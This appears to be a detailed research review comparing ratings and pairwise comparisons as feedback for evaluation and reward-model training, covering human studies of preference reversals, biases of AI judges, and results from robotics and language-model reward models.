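Comparing the reliability of comparative judgement and ordinary marking can be unfair even when the figures are accurate, because an essay's comparative score pools many judgements by several people, while an ordinary mark may come from one examiner. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* raises this issue about 150 English essays that different groups of examiners had compared in adaptive pairs, compared in random pairs and marked in the usual way. A fair test would give both methods the same number of judgements or the same amount of time.

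### Agreement per hour

In the painting study, the experts who rated the 150 paintings also compared them on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. Zhao and colleagues measured how well each expert's ranking matched the panel's. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

But these rankings come from very different amounts of data. On each criterion, an expert rated each painting once but compared it with others about 24 times. Comparing took 108 expert-hours and rating took 7. Depending on the expert, the median time was 21 to 28 seconds per comparison and 12 to 46 seconds per rating, so the extra hours came from the number of pairs, not slower judgements.

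Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs, so that both methods gave the same number of judgments. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings. All five experts in a panel agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared and 29% when they rated.

This test still favours comparisons somewhat. A five-point scale forces many ties among 50 paintings, and the experts did all their rating first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. The advantage of comparisons is probably real, but it is modest given that they took 15 times as long. The researchers could have spent those 108 hours collecting ratings from more experts, and averaging them would have narrowed the gap and might have closed it.

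Their data hint at this. One expert's comparisons, about 7 hours of work, gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings, about an hour and a half of work in total, gave one that correlated 0.91 with the full panel of raters. (Three experts make up more than half of a panel of five, which raises their figure.)

### Where comparing is difficult

Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues used half of them. Using fewer pairs can work, but comparing is still repetitive. *Scale Separation Reliability* notes that exam researchers have considered comparative judgement inefficient since its early days, and cites the task's monotony as a practical problem. People in some robotics studies also found rating less tiring than comparing.

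Long items are harder to compare because the annotator has to keep both in mind. Song and colleagues divided their texts into three groups by length and found that translators who evaluated texts side by side agreed most on the shortest ones. They suspect that weighing accuracy, style and other qualities in two texts at once overloads people, which might also explain why simply choosing the better text improved agreement so little.

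Items of nearly equal quality are also hard to compare. When Zhao and colleagues showed experts the same pair twice, individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Some never called a tie, while others called one for up to a quarter of pairs, and those who called more ties agreed less with the panel. So people differ in how they use "tie", much as they differ in how they use a rating of 5.

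People comparing two items may also favour one position. Painting A won between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the expert. If the paintings had been assigned to position A at random, A should have won about half of the pairs that had a winner. This looks like a bias, though the way the researchers arranged the pairs could also explain it. Showing each pair in both orders, as Yannakakis and Hallam did, reveals such a bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

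With enough answers, the choice between ratings and comparisons may matter less for the final ranking. *Comparing Likert Scales and Condorcet Ranking* (Sageder et al., 2019) found that ratings and rankings put the options in a user study in a similar order. In one data set in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores computed from people's comparisons. For Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms, the correlation between ratings and comparisons rose from 0.85 with three answers per term to 0.93 with twenty.

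## Why do the same responses get different verdicts when rated and when compared?

Ratings and comparisons can produce similar rankings when researchers average many answers, but they often conflict on a single pair of items. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the first large test of this on language model text in *Peering Through Preferences*. Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and also judged pairs, choosing the better response or calling the two equal. Workers on Mechanical Turk did the same for 500 of the pairs.

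The choices inferred from the ratings differed from the choices made in direct comparisons on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5.

### Ties and opposite choices

Most of these disagreements were between a tie and a choice:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict** | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| **Tie in one form, choice in the other** | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| **Opposite choices** | 14.2% | 8.9% |

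A seven-point scale produces many ties, especially here, where about 80% of the ratings were above 4. If the researchers rounded average ratings to whole numbers, as they did when measuring agreement between annotators, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5. A coarse scale can't explain all the disagreements, though, because in 17.5% of pairs one response was rated higher but the people comparing the two called them equal.

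Ratings and comparisons both favored one response in 41.5% of the human pairs, and they favored opposite responses in about a third of those. Noise alone could produce this much conflict, even though unrelated verdicts would conflict only half the time. If every pair has a truly better response, and each method identifies it 78% of the time with independent mistakes, then exactly one verdict is wrong with probability 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.34. People are about this inconsistent when they answer the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 cases.

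The human ratings and comparisons also came from different workers, 13 for each form. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as if the same annotators had done both. Bansal and colleagues checked how well people agree with each other when they all make comparisons. They matched one person's choice against the majority of three others, gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Changing the form of feedback therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person to compare. Verdicts pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's, so the form may still have had some effect, but we can't tell how much from the 59% figure.

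GPT-3.5 both rated and compared the responses, at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, and its ratings and comparisons still favored opposite responses in 38% of the pairs where both picked a winner. This looks like better evidence that the form of feedback affects the verdict, but the instructions also differed. The model was told to think step by step before rating but to print only its choice when comparing. Such details can affect an AI judge's verdicts. When Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded a comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

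Later judges are also inconsistent. In a smaller test by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls this "score-comparison inconsistency" and describes language models that score lower than another model but beat it in direct comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators score both responses in a pair while looking at both, to separate the effect of seeing two responses from the effect of giving a different kind of answer. These scores used the same 1 to 7 scale as the single ratings but led to a different verdict on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers conclude that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses. That is plausible, but they don't report how often two rounds of single ratings would have disagreed, so some or all of the 58% could be noise.

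They also asked a few annotators for their reasons. In one case, annotators who compared the responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters rewarding density and comparers caring more about accuracy. The examples suggest that the two groups judged responses by different qualities, but they don't show which qualities each group generally favors.

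### Which model looks better

The form of feedback also affected the evaluation of finished models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

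| | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **People compared the responses** | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| **People rated the responses** | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each reward model beat the other when evaluated with the kind of feedback it was trained on. But the 0.7-point lead under ratings means little, since a win rate measured on 553 instructions typically varies by about 2 points by chance. The 5.9-point lead under comparisons is more substantial, though it comes from a single experiment. A developer who evaluated the two models only with ratings would have seen no real difference between them.

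### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Psychologists had found similar conflicts long before language models. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw two dictionaries side by side and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices they were willing to pay:

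| | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 entries, like new** | $24 | $19 |
| **20,000 entries, torn cover** | $20 | $27 |

The $4 difference between the dictionaries seen alone could be due to chance, but the change from one column to the other is too large to be chance. All the students answered with a price, so a difference in the kind of answer can't explain the reversal.

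According to Hsee, the verdicts differ because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely mainly on the cover. Those who see both can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

The same could happen with a language model's responses. Suppose one answer about a medicine neatly lists five side effects, and another lists ten but contains a spelling mistake. Someone who rates only the second answer will notice the mistake, but someone who rates only the first may not know that the list is incomplete. A person who sees both can tell that the first answer leaves out half of the side effects.

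Hsee tested the explanation by making a hard quality easier to judge. In a study with 202 students, one CD player had better sound, with a distortion of 0.003%, and another had more distortion, 0.01%, but held 20 discs instead of 5. Few people know what a distortion of 0.01% means. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

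| | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|
| **Side by side** | $228 | $204 |
| **Alone** | $212 | $256 |
| **Side by side, range of distortion given** | $222 | $186 |
| **Alone, range of distortion given** | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once the students knew that most players have distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because only the information about the range had changed.

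A similar experiment suggests one reason why ratings produce so many ties. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar test. When the students didn't know the usual scores, they gave the applicant an average of 5.1 for a test score of 1,100 and 5.8 for 1,400. When they knew these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. An annotator who doesn't know what range of responses to expect may likewise give nearly the same rating to responses of very different quality.

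### Choosing a bet and naming its price

Hsee kept the kind of answer fixed and varied how many items people saw. An older line of research varies the kind of answer as well. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

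Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic show that random mistakes around a single preference, which would produce conflicts in both directions, cannot account for these numbers.

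They suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds. The prices fit this account, averaging 7 cents below a bet's true average value for the safer bets and $3.56 above it for the riskier ones. People choosing between bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

The effect was smaller when another group named the highest price they would pay, but it appeared again when 14 students played for real money. One student chose the safer bet all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Two refused, even after hearing how someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly. Another said that a bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being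 compared with something". Lichtenstein and Slovic's later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

### Is there one preference behind both answers?

If ratings and comparisons are two noisy measurements of the same latent utility, collecting more answers should make their results agree, as it roughly did for the words and phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study.

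The dictionary and bet examples suggest instead that people care about the same things when they rate and when they compare, but weigh them differently. If so, collecting more answers would make each ranking more certain without removing the conflict between them. For example, twenty thousand students who saw one dictionary at a time would presumably still pay more for the one with the intact cover.

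Citing decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled opinion until someone asks, and then build one from whatever comes to mind or answer just to be cooperative. They think a learner can reasonably infer a weak preference if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But a standard noise model can't distinguish that person from someone who has no preference or someone who responds to the wording of the question.

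Ghafouri and colleagues found in two data sets that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful. Unstable answers can therefore change the labels a model learns from, but this result concerns annotators' consistency in general, not conflicts between ratings and comparisons. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they expect the worst problems with questions about values.

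Economists who survey people about the value of clean water also have no correct answer to check against. One of their tests is convergent validity, which checks whether different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave such a survey to six language models. The two newest passed every test of economic theory that could be scored, such as demand falling as price rises, but their results diverged on convergent validity. So sensible answers to one kind of question don't guarantee that another kind will lead to the same conclusion.

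If ratings and comparisons do weigh things differently, comparisons are sometimes clearly better. In Hsee (1998), people who saw one set of dishes at a time judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which contains everything in the smaller one.

In other cases neither verdict is a mistake. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of a dispute between neighbours. When people saw two settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone can reasonably care about both money and equal treatment, and the answers don't show how much weight the person really gives to each.

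The table from Bansal and colleagues can't show whether its conflicts have a systematic cause. Opposite choices are about equally common in each direction (7.8% and 6.4% for people), but "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so this would be true even if one form consistently favoured, say, longer responses. Lichtenstein and Slovic could see a pattern because they had predicted which bet each form would favour.

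### An assertive tone and other distractions

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how features chosen in advance affect AI judges' verdicts. They had responses rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep all factual content, including errors, unchanged. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

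In one experiment, researchers took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, and rewrote the response in each pair that the judge had liked less. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response. An assertive tone flipped 35.5% of comparisons and 9.0% of verdicts based on scores from 1 to 7. The figures for the other two features were almost the same.

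In another experiment, a program had confirmed that the responses followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions. The judges were prompted to consider only those instructions, so a response and its rewritten version deserved a tie. Judges who rated the responses gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges who compared them called a tie in only 2% to 7%.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust than comparisons, but both of their measures give scores an advantage. Suppose a judge has a bias toward an assertive tone worth 0.3 points. If it compares two otherwise equal responses, the assertive one always wins. If it scores them separately in whole numbers, the scores differ only when the extra 0.3 carries the assertive one over a rounding boundary, which happens in about 30% of pairs. The same bias therefore shows up more than three times as often in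 comparisons. If both responses already deserve a 7, the top score, the bias never shows up in the scores. Responses that follow every instruction are likely to be near the top of the scale.

The same problem affects flips. If the two responses score 5 and 6, the lower one has to gain two whole points when rewritten to overtake the other, whereas in a comparison the original gap may have been tiny. The paper describes weighting each score by its probability, which would give finer values, but it also calls the scores discrete and reports many exact ties, so the scores were probably rounded at some point. The MT-Bench test also lacks a neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may have happened because the rewriting model improved the text in other ways.

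*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI models that judge recorded speech, found a bias that showed up in direct comparisons but not in average scores. Making recordings louder changed one judge's average score by 0.000, but when comparing two versions, the judge chose the louder one 59% of the time.

A further experiment by Tripathi and colleagues avoids most of these objections. They paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, so the correct verdict was no longer a tie. Scores and comparisons both usually identified the better response. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores. Coarse scores get no credit for ties here, so this is the best evidence that comparing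 made the judges easier to distract. The experiment used only the two large judges and tested only one feature, tone.

They also made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. Those models then rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

### When a tie in the scores is wrong

Ties are appropriate when responses are equally good by design, but most pairs differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. The judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so a finer scale didn't make it draw finer distinctions.

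In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though the reference scores supplied with the data favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Judged by that reference, then, many of the ties hid real differences in quality. Agreement was 66.3% when the gap between the reference scores was small and 94.1% when it was large.

Yagubyan draws a less favourable conclusion about comparisons from 29 pairs of responses, which two smaller OpenAI models judged 50 times by rating and 50 times by comparison. The judges usually picked a winner, even though the average gap between the scores they gave the two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 10. Yagubyan takes this to mean that a forced choice can exaggerate a weak or non-existent preference. But the scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which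 left little room for differences. The gaps were also not statistically significant, but the test was for whether one model's responses scored higher overall across the 29 tasks. Such a test can miss real gaps that favour one model on some tasks and the other on the rest.

How much this matters depends on what the judgements are for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI judges are most inconsistent on close pairs, which matter least for ranking models correctly. Close pairs matter more for a reward model that has to learn the size of small differences. A consistent bias towards assertive text could also teach such a model to reward an assertive tone.

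The results on AI judges seem to contradict Hsee's. A torn cover, which is a superficial flaw, mattered more to people who saw one dictionary, whereas an assertive tone mattered more to judges who saw two responses. Hsee's hypothesis is consistent with both. A broken formatting instruction is easy to spot in a single response, so a second response adds little. Assertiveness may be harder to judge alone, so tone gains weight in a comparison. If so, comparing should help when the important quality is hard to judge alone, such as completeness, and hurt when the important quality is easy to check alone but a distracting one is not. Zhao and colleagues' results with experts judging Chinese paintings fit the first half of that prediction, since comparing tended to improve the experts' agreement most on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

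The second half has not been tested on people. Tripathi and colleagues used only AI judges, and the human study of assertive tone they cite did not vary the form of feedback. A direct test would have the same people rate and compare responses with and without an assertive tone, and repeat some judgements in each form to measure noise.

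## Which form of feedback trains better reward models, and does combining them help?

If ratings and comparisons lead to different verdicts on the same items, they should also train different reward models. Researchers have tested this by training agents on each form. Most of them gave both forms the same number of answers, which lets the comparer see twice as many items as the rater. The tests in robotics and games came out as follows:

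| | Who gave the feedback | Held equal | Better agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano and colleagues, robotics** | A program | Answers | Comparisons |
| **Christiano and colleagues, Atari** | A program | Answers | Neither overall |
| **White and colleagues, simulation** | A program | Answers | Ratings, with the right number of classes |
| **White and colleagues, user study** | 20 people | Time | Ratings, or no difference |
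| ***Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*** | A program | Answers | Ratings, or no difference |
| **Metz and colleagues** | A program | Answers | Neither overall |

### Perfect scores against perfect comparisons

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced their comparisons with each segment's true return and trained the reward model to predict it by least squares. They used 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. The returns contained more information than the comparisons, but the comparisons worked much better in robotics.

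The researchers suspect that the scale of the rewards caused the problem. Suppose the delivery robot once gets stuck for ten hours and receives a return of −600. A model that misses this return by 10% has a squared error of 3,600. A model that swaps the returns of runs A and C, 6 and 1, has a total squared error of only 50. Least squares therefore mainly fits the exact values of extreme returns. The comparison loss, by contrast, is close to zero once the model ranks the stuck run far below the others.

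The Atari experiments clipped the rewards, so the model mostly had to predict their sign. The two forms of feedback produced quite different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. This suggests that the robotics result mainly shows the difficulty of fitting raw returns of very different sizes. Ratings from 1 to 10 can't vary that widely, so the result is weak evidence about human ratings.

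Christiano and colleagues also measured how useful human comparisons were relative to comparisons made by a program. In the robotics tasks, the human comparisons were between half as useful and equally useful, except in one task where they were more useful. The instructions for that task told people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. The researchers did not run this check for scores.

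### Thirty minutes with each form

In the user study by White and colleagues, 20 people without experience of the tasks each trained a simulated robot twice, once by rating clips and once by comparing them. The order was random, and both methods got the same amount of time, 30 minutes. Seven people trained a running robot called Cheetah, seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. The clips lasted one to two seconds. There were only two rating classes, so people chose between two answers with either method, and ratings had no advantage from a finer scale.

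People gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is roughly 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in half an hour. Because each comparison has two clips, people making comparisons watched more clips in that time, about 520. A comparison took only 62% longer than a rating. This may be partly because people need time to understand what is happening in a short clip, as Christiano and colleagues found, and the second clip shows the same robot. With Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

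Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons for Cheetah, and better for the swimmer. Agents learned to backflip from both forms of feedback, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked closer to what they wanted. One of the researchers also gave both forms of feedback as an expert and got better results with ratings, but did only one run for each. The samples were small, and results varied widely between participants. One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah with a final reward below −10, when most of the others ended above 20. Ratings did clearly better when the researchers plotted only the three best participants for each task, but picking participants by their results makes that comparison much less convincing.

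The participants found comparing more difficult and mentally demanding than rating, and it left them more insecure and discouraged. They also felt they did better when rating. Yet they liked the two forms equally, and one preferred comparing because it was more challenging. This goes against the usual argument that comparisons are easier for people, but the participants only had to rate clips "good" or "bad", which is about the easiest scale there is. The easiest scale may not be the most useful, since when one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

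The best number of rating classes also varied in the simulations, where a program gave 1,000 answers for a walking robot and 2,000 for a four-legged one. Ratings beat comparisons when they used five or six classes for the walker and two or three for the four-legged robot, where more classes made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced class boundaries suited one task and not the other. A developer who picked the wrong number of classes could therefore lose the advantage of using ratings.

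### R4 against three methods that use comparisons

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tests R4, the method that ranks one run from each rating class, against three stronger competitors. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience whenever the reward model changes, SURF adds data augmentation, and QPA collects feedback on the agent's recent behaviour. A program supplied all the feedback on six simulated robotics tasks, with five training runs per task. R4 learned significantly faster than all three competitors on three tasks and reached significantly higher returns on four.

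Each comparison counted as one label, though it showed two trajectories. Counting trajectories instead would have halved the number of comparisons and probably widened R4's lead. Counting time would also have favoured R4, if people take longer to compare than to rate by as much as they did in the study by White and colleagues.

But R4 had a different advantage, because the program never made a mistake. This favours ratings, since the main argument for comparisons is that people make fewer mistakes with them. R4's classes also changed during training. At first they separated poor runs finely, then those classes were merged when better runs appeared. A program can adjust to such changes perfectly, but people might not.

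R4 also used its own way of picking trajectories and asked for more feedback early in training. These additions probably don't explain its lead, since R4 did about as well without them in two of the three tasks where the researchers removed them. The competing methods did worse when given the same feedback schedule.

In a separate study, eight people rated clips and reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them compared clips, so the study shows that rating is easy but not that it is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of new preference-learning algorithms were tested with people other than their authors.

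### A slider instead of a choice

Wilde and colleagues compared their slider for strength of preference with a plain choice that had an "about equal" option. Both show two trajectories, so equal numbers of questions also mean equal numbers of items. In two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, participants taught a robot arm how to serve a drink. They answered ten questions of each kind. The first study picked these at random, and the second picked the questions that should be most informative. (The first study also tried informative questions, but only with the slider.)

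| | Slider | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction of new answers, random questions** | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| **Prediction of new answers, informative questions** | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| **Satisfaction with the robot (1 to 5), random questions** | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| **Satisfaction with the robot (1 to 5), informative questions** | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| **Ease of answering (1 to 5), first study** | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| **Ease of answering (1 to 5), second study** | 3.6 | 4.6 |

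The first two rows are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero mean better predictions. The robot clearly learned more about people's preferences from the slider, though people found choices easier. The new answers all came from sliders, which might have favoured the reward functions learned from sliders. But when the researchers tested the first study's predictions on a mix of slider answers and choices, the slider still did better.

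Neither difference in people's satisfaction with the robot was statistically significant, despite the better predictions. The task may have been too easy. Most people were happy with the result after ten questions, and a robot can find the best trajectory without knowing how two mediocre ones compare. Simulations of a driving task showed the same pattern. With informative questions, the slider raised the match between learned and true reward weights from about 0.8 to about 0.9 after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match, but the robot that learned from choices already earned about 97% of the best possible reward.

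### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues ran a broader test of six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. A program generated 10,000 answers of each type in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally trained the best agents. Ordinary comparisons had no consistent advantage, and other types matched or beat them in several environments.

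As the researchers then added more noise, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons each lost more accuracy than the one trained on scores for groups of situations. The agents' performance often suffered less than the reward models' accuracy, and moderate noise sometimes improved it. Having fewer answers noticeably worsened the results from ratings but had relatively little effect on those from comparisons. That difference may be partly artificial, because the program had set the rating scale using all 10,000 segments.

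Metz and colleagues show that a network can learn about as well from ratings as from comparisons, and they conclude that their results challenge the presumed superiority of comparisons. But their program simulated noisy comparisons by adding noise to each segment's return and then checking which was higher. This assumes that people compare items by mentally scoring each one, an assumption that failed when Shah and colleagues tested it on online workers. The simulation therefore leaves out any extra reliability that people gain from seeing two items together.

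An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good agent. In the Ant environment, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true ones, but the agents did poorly. In the Humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated much less. Researchers who measure only the accuracy of the reward model might therefore pick the wrong form of feedback.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

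For language models, the closest test is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which collected human ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw two responses, rated each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers fitted one group of reward models to the ratings by least squares and another to the comparisons with Bradley-Terry losses. All started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

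The table gives their scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right if it scores the better response higher.

| | Trained on this feedback alone | Trained on helpfulness ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness ratings** | 93.0 | |
| **Comparisons, direction only** | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| **Comparisons, strength as a margin** | 91.5 | 93.0 |
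| **Comparisons, strength as a multiplier** | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons score 0.3 points apart. Each score has a standard error of about half a point with this many prompts, so this is effectively a tie. The researchers conclude that the form of feedback matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave, including the strength of their preferences.

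All three comparison models scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when their training started from the ratings model, so adding ratings to comparisons probably helps. It is less clear that adding comparisons to ratings helps, because the three combined models differ from the ratings model by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points. Exaggerating the changes that the comparisons had made to the ratings model raised the best score by 0.4 points, to 94.1, but the researchers tried nearly 30 settings for this step, so the gain is weak evidence. The combined models also learned from two kinds of answer per pair, so a fairer test would give a model trained on only one kind twice as many answers.

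The tie on RewardBench might not carry over to ratings that people give one response at a time. Annotators for this data set had the unusual advantage of rating with both responses in view, and in the translation study by Song and colleagues, seeing a second text made scores more consistent. The annotators also compared the responses straight after rating them, and may have wanted their answers to agree. The strength of preference did correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

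The comparisons still added some detail. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating. This may be why converting the ratings into pairs produced worse Bradley-Terry models in the researchers' early experiments.

### Newer data and harder benchmarks

For the successor to this data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave only graded comparisons, with short written reasons. Its more than 40,000 pairs of responses cover general topics, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Wang, Zeng and colleagues no longer use RewardBench, because the top models score above 95% and formatting reveals some of its correct answers.

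They use two harder tests instead. In RM-Bench, many of the wrong responses are copies of a right one with a small error added, and some are longer or more neatly formatted than the right one. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in areas such as logic, maths and programming. In the results below, "2024" refers to HelpSteer2-Preference and "2025" to its successor:

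| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 ratings and comparisons combined** | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| **2024 comparisons, newer Llama model** | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| **2025 comparisons, English** | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| **2025 comparisons, other languages** | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| **2025 comparisons, all, with written critiques** | 82.7 | 75.1 |

The combined model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench comes last here. The model in the second row learned from the 2024 comparisons without any ratings and did better on both tests. It also started from a newer version of Llama, so its lead isn't good evidence against combining ratings and comparisons. But the gain from combining them was small enough for a change of starting model to outweigh it.

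Like ratings, graded comparisons can have a calibration problem. Annotators from one company mostly called a response "better", while those from another, who handled other languages, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. If training caused the difference, a loss multiplied by the stated strength will give one company's answers more weight for no good reason.

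As in robotics, the most accurate reward model did not train the best policy. Wang and colleagues used three of these reward models to train a language model that initially scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard. The reward model trained on other languages had the highest RM-Bench score of the three, but it raised the language model's Arena-Hard score only to 69.8. The combined 2024 reward model raised it to 80.7, and the English reward model raised it to 87.0. This may be partly because each policy trained on its own reward model's prompts. Arena-Hard also uses an AI judge, which may favor different qualities from those RM-Bench measures.

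The last row of the table is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of a response before scoring it. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised its results to 84.0 and 78.6. The method had failed with the ordinary language model, so this version started from one trained to reason, and that change may account for some of the improvement. A single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as one from a Bradley-Terry model, which makes the method impractical for most reinforcement learning.

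A generative model can also read two responses together and write which is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested this by training a model on the annotators' written reasons, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. Training the model to output only the choice raised the score to 90.0, still below all the models that score responses separately. The researchers suspect that the joint task is harder because the model has to judge both responses and then compare its judgements.

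This seems to conflict with Landesberg's 2026 test, in which GPT-5 often gave responses equal scores but found differences when it compared them. But GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, while a trained reward model outputs a continuous number and almost never produces ties. Separate scoring may therefore work well with a trained reward model even if it works badly with a prompted judge. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't test this directly.

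### One utility behind both forms

Training on ratings first and comparisons second is a simple way to use both, but the second stage can erase the meaning that the ratings gave the scores. The ratings in HelpSteer2 run from 0 to 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful response. After both stages, the final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and no longer matched that scale.

A joint likelihood uses all the answers at once. It assumes that each item i has one latent utility r_i and that both kinds of answer depend on it. If the answers are independent given the utilities, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

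log-likelihood = sum of log P(rating of i | r_i) + sum of log P(choice between i and j | r_i − r_j)

The first part can be an ordered logit and the second a Bradley-Terry model. The learner then searches for the reward function, cut points and noise levels that maximize the total.

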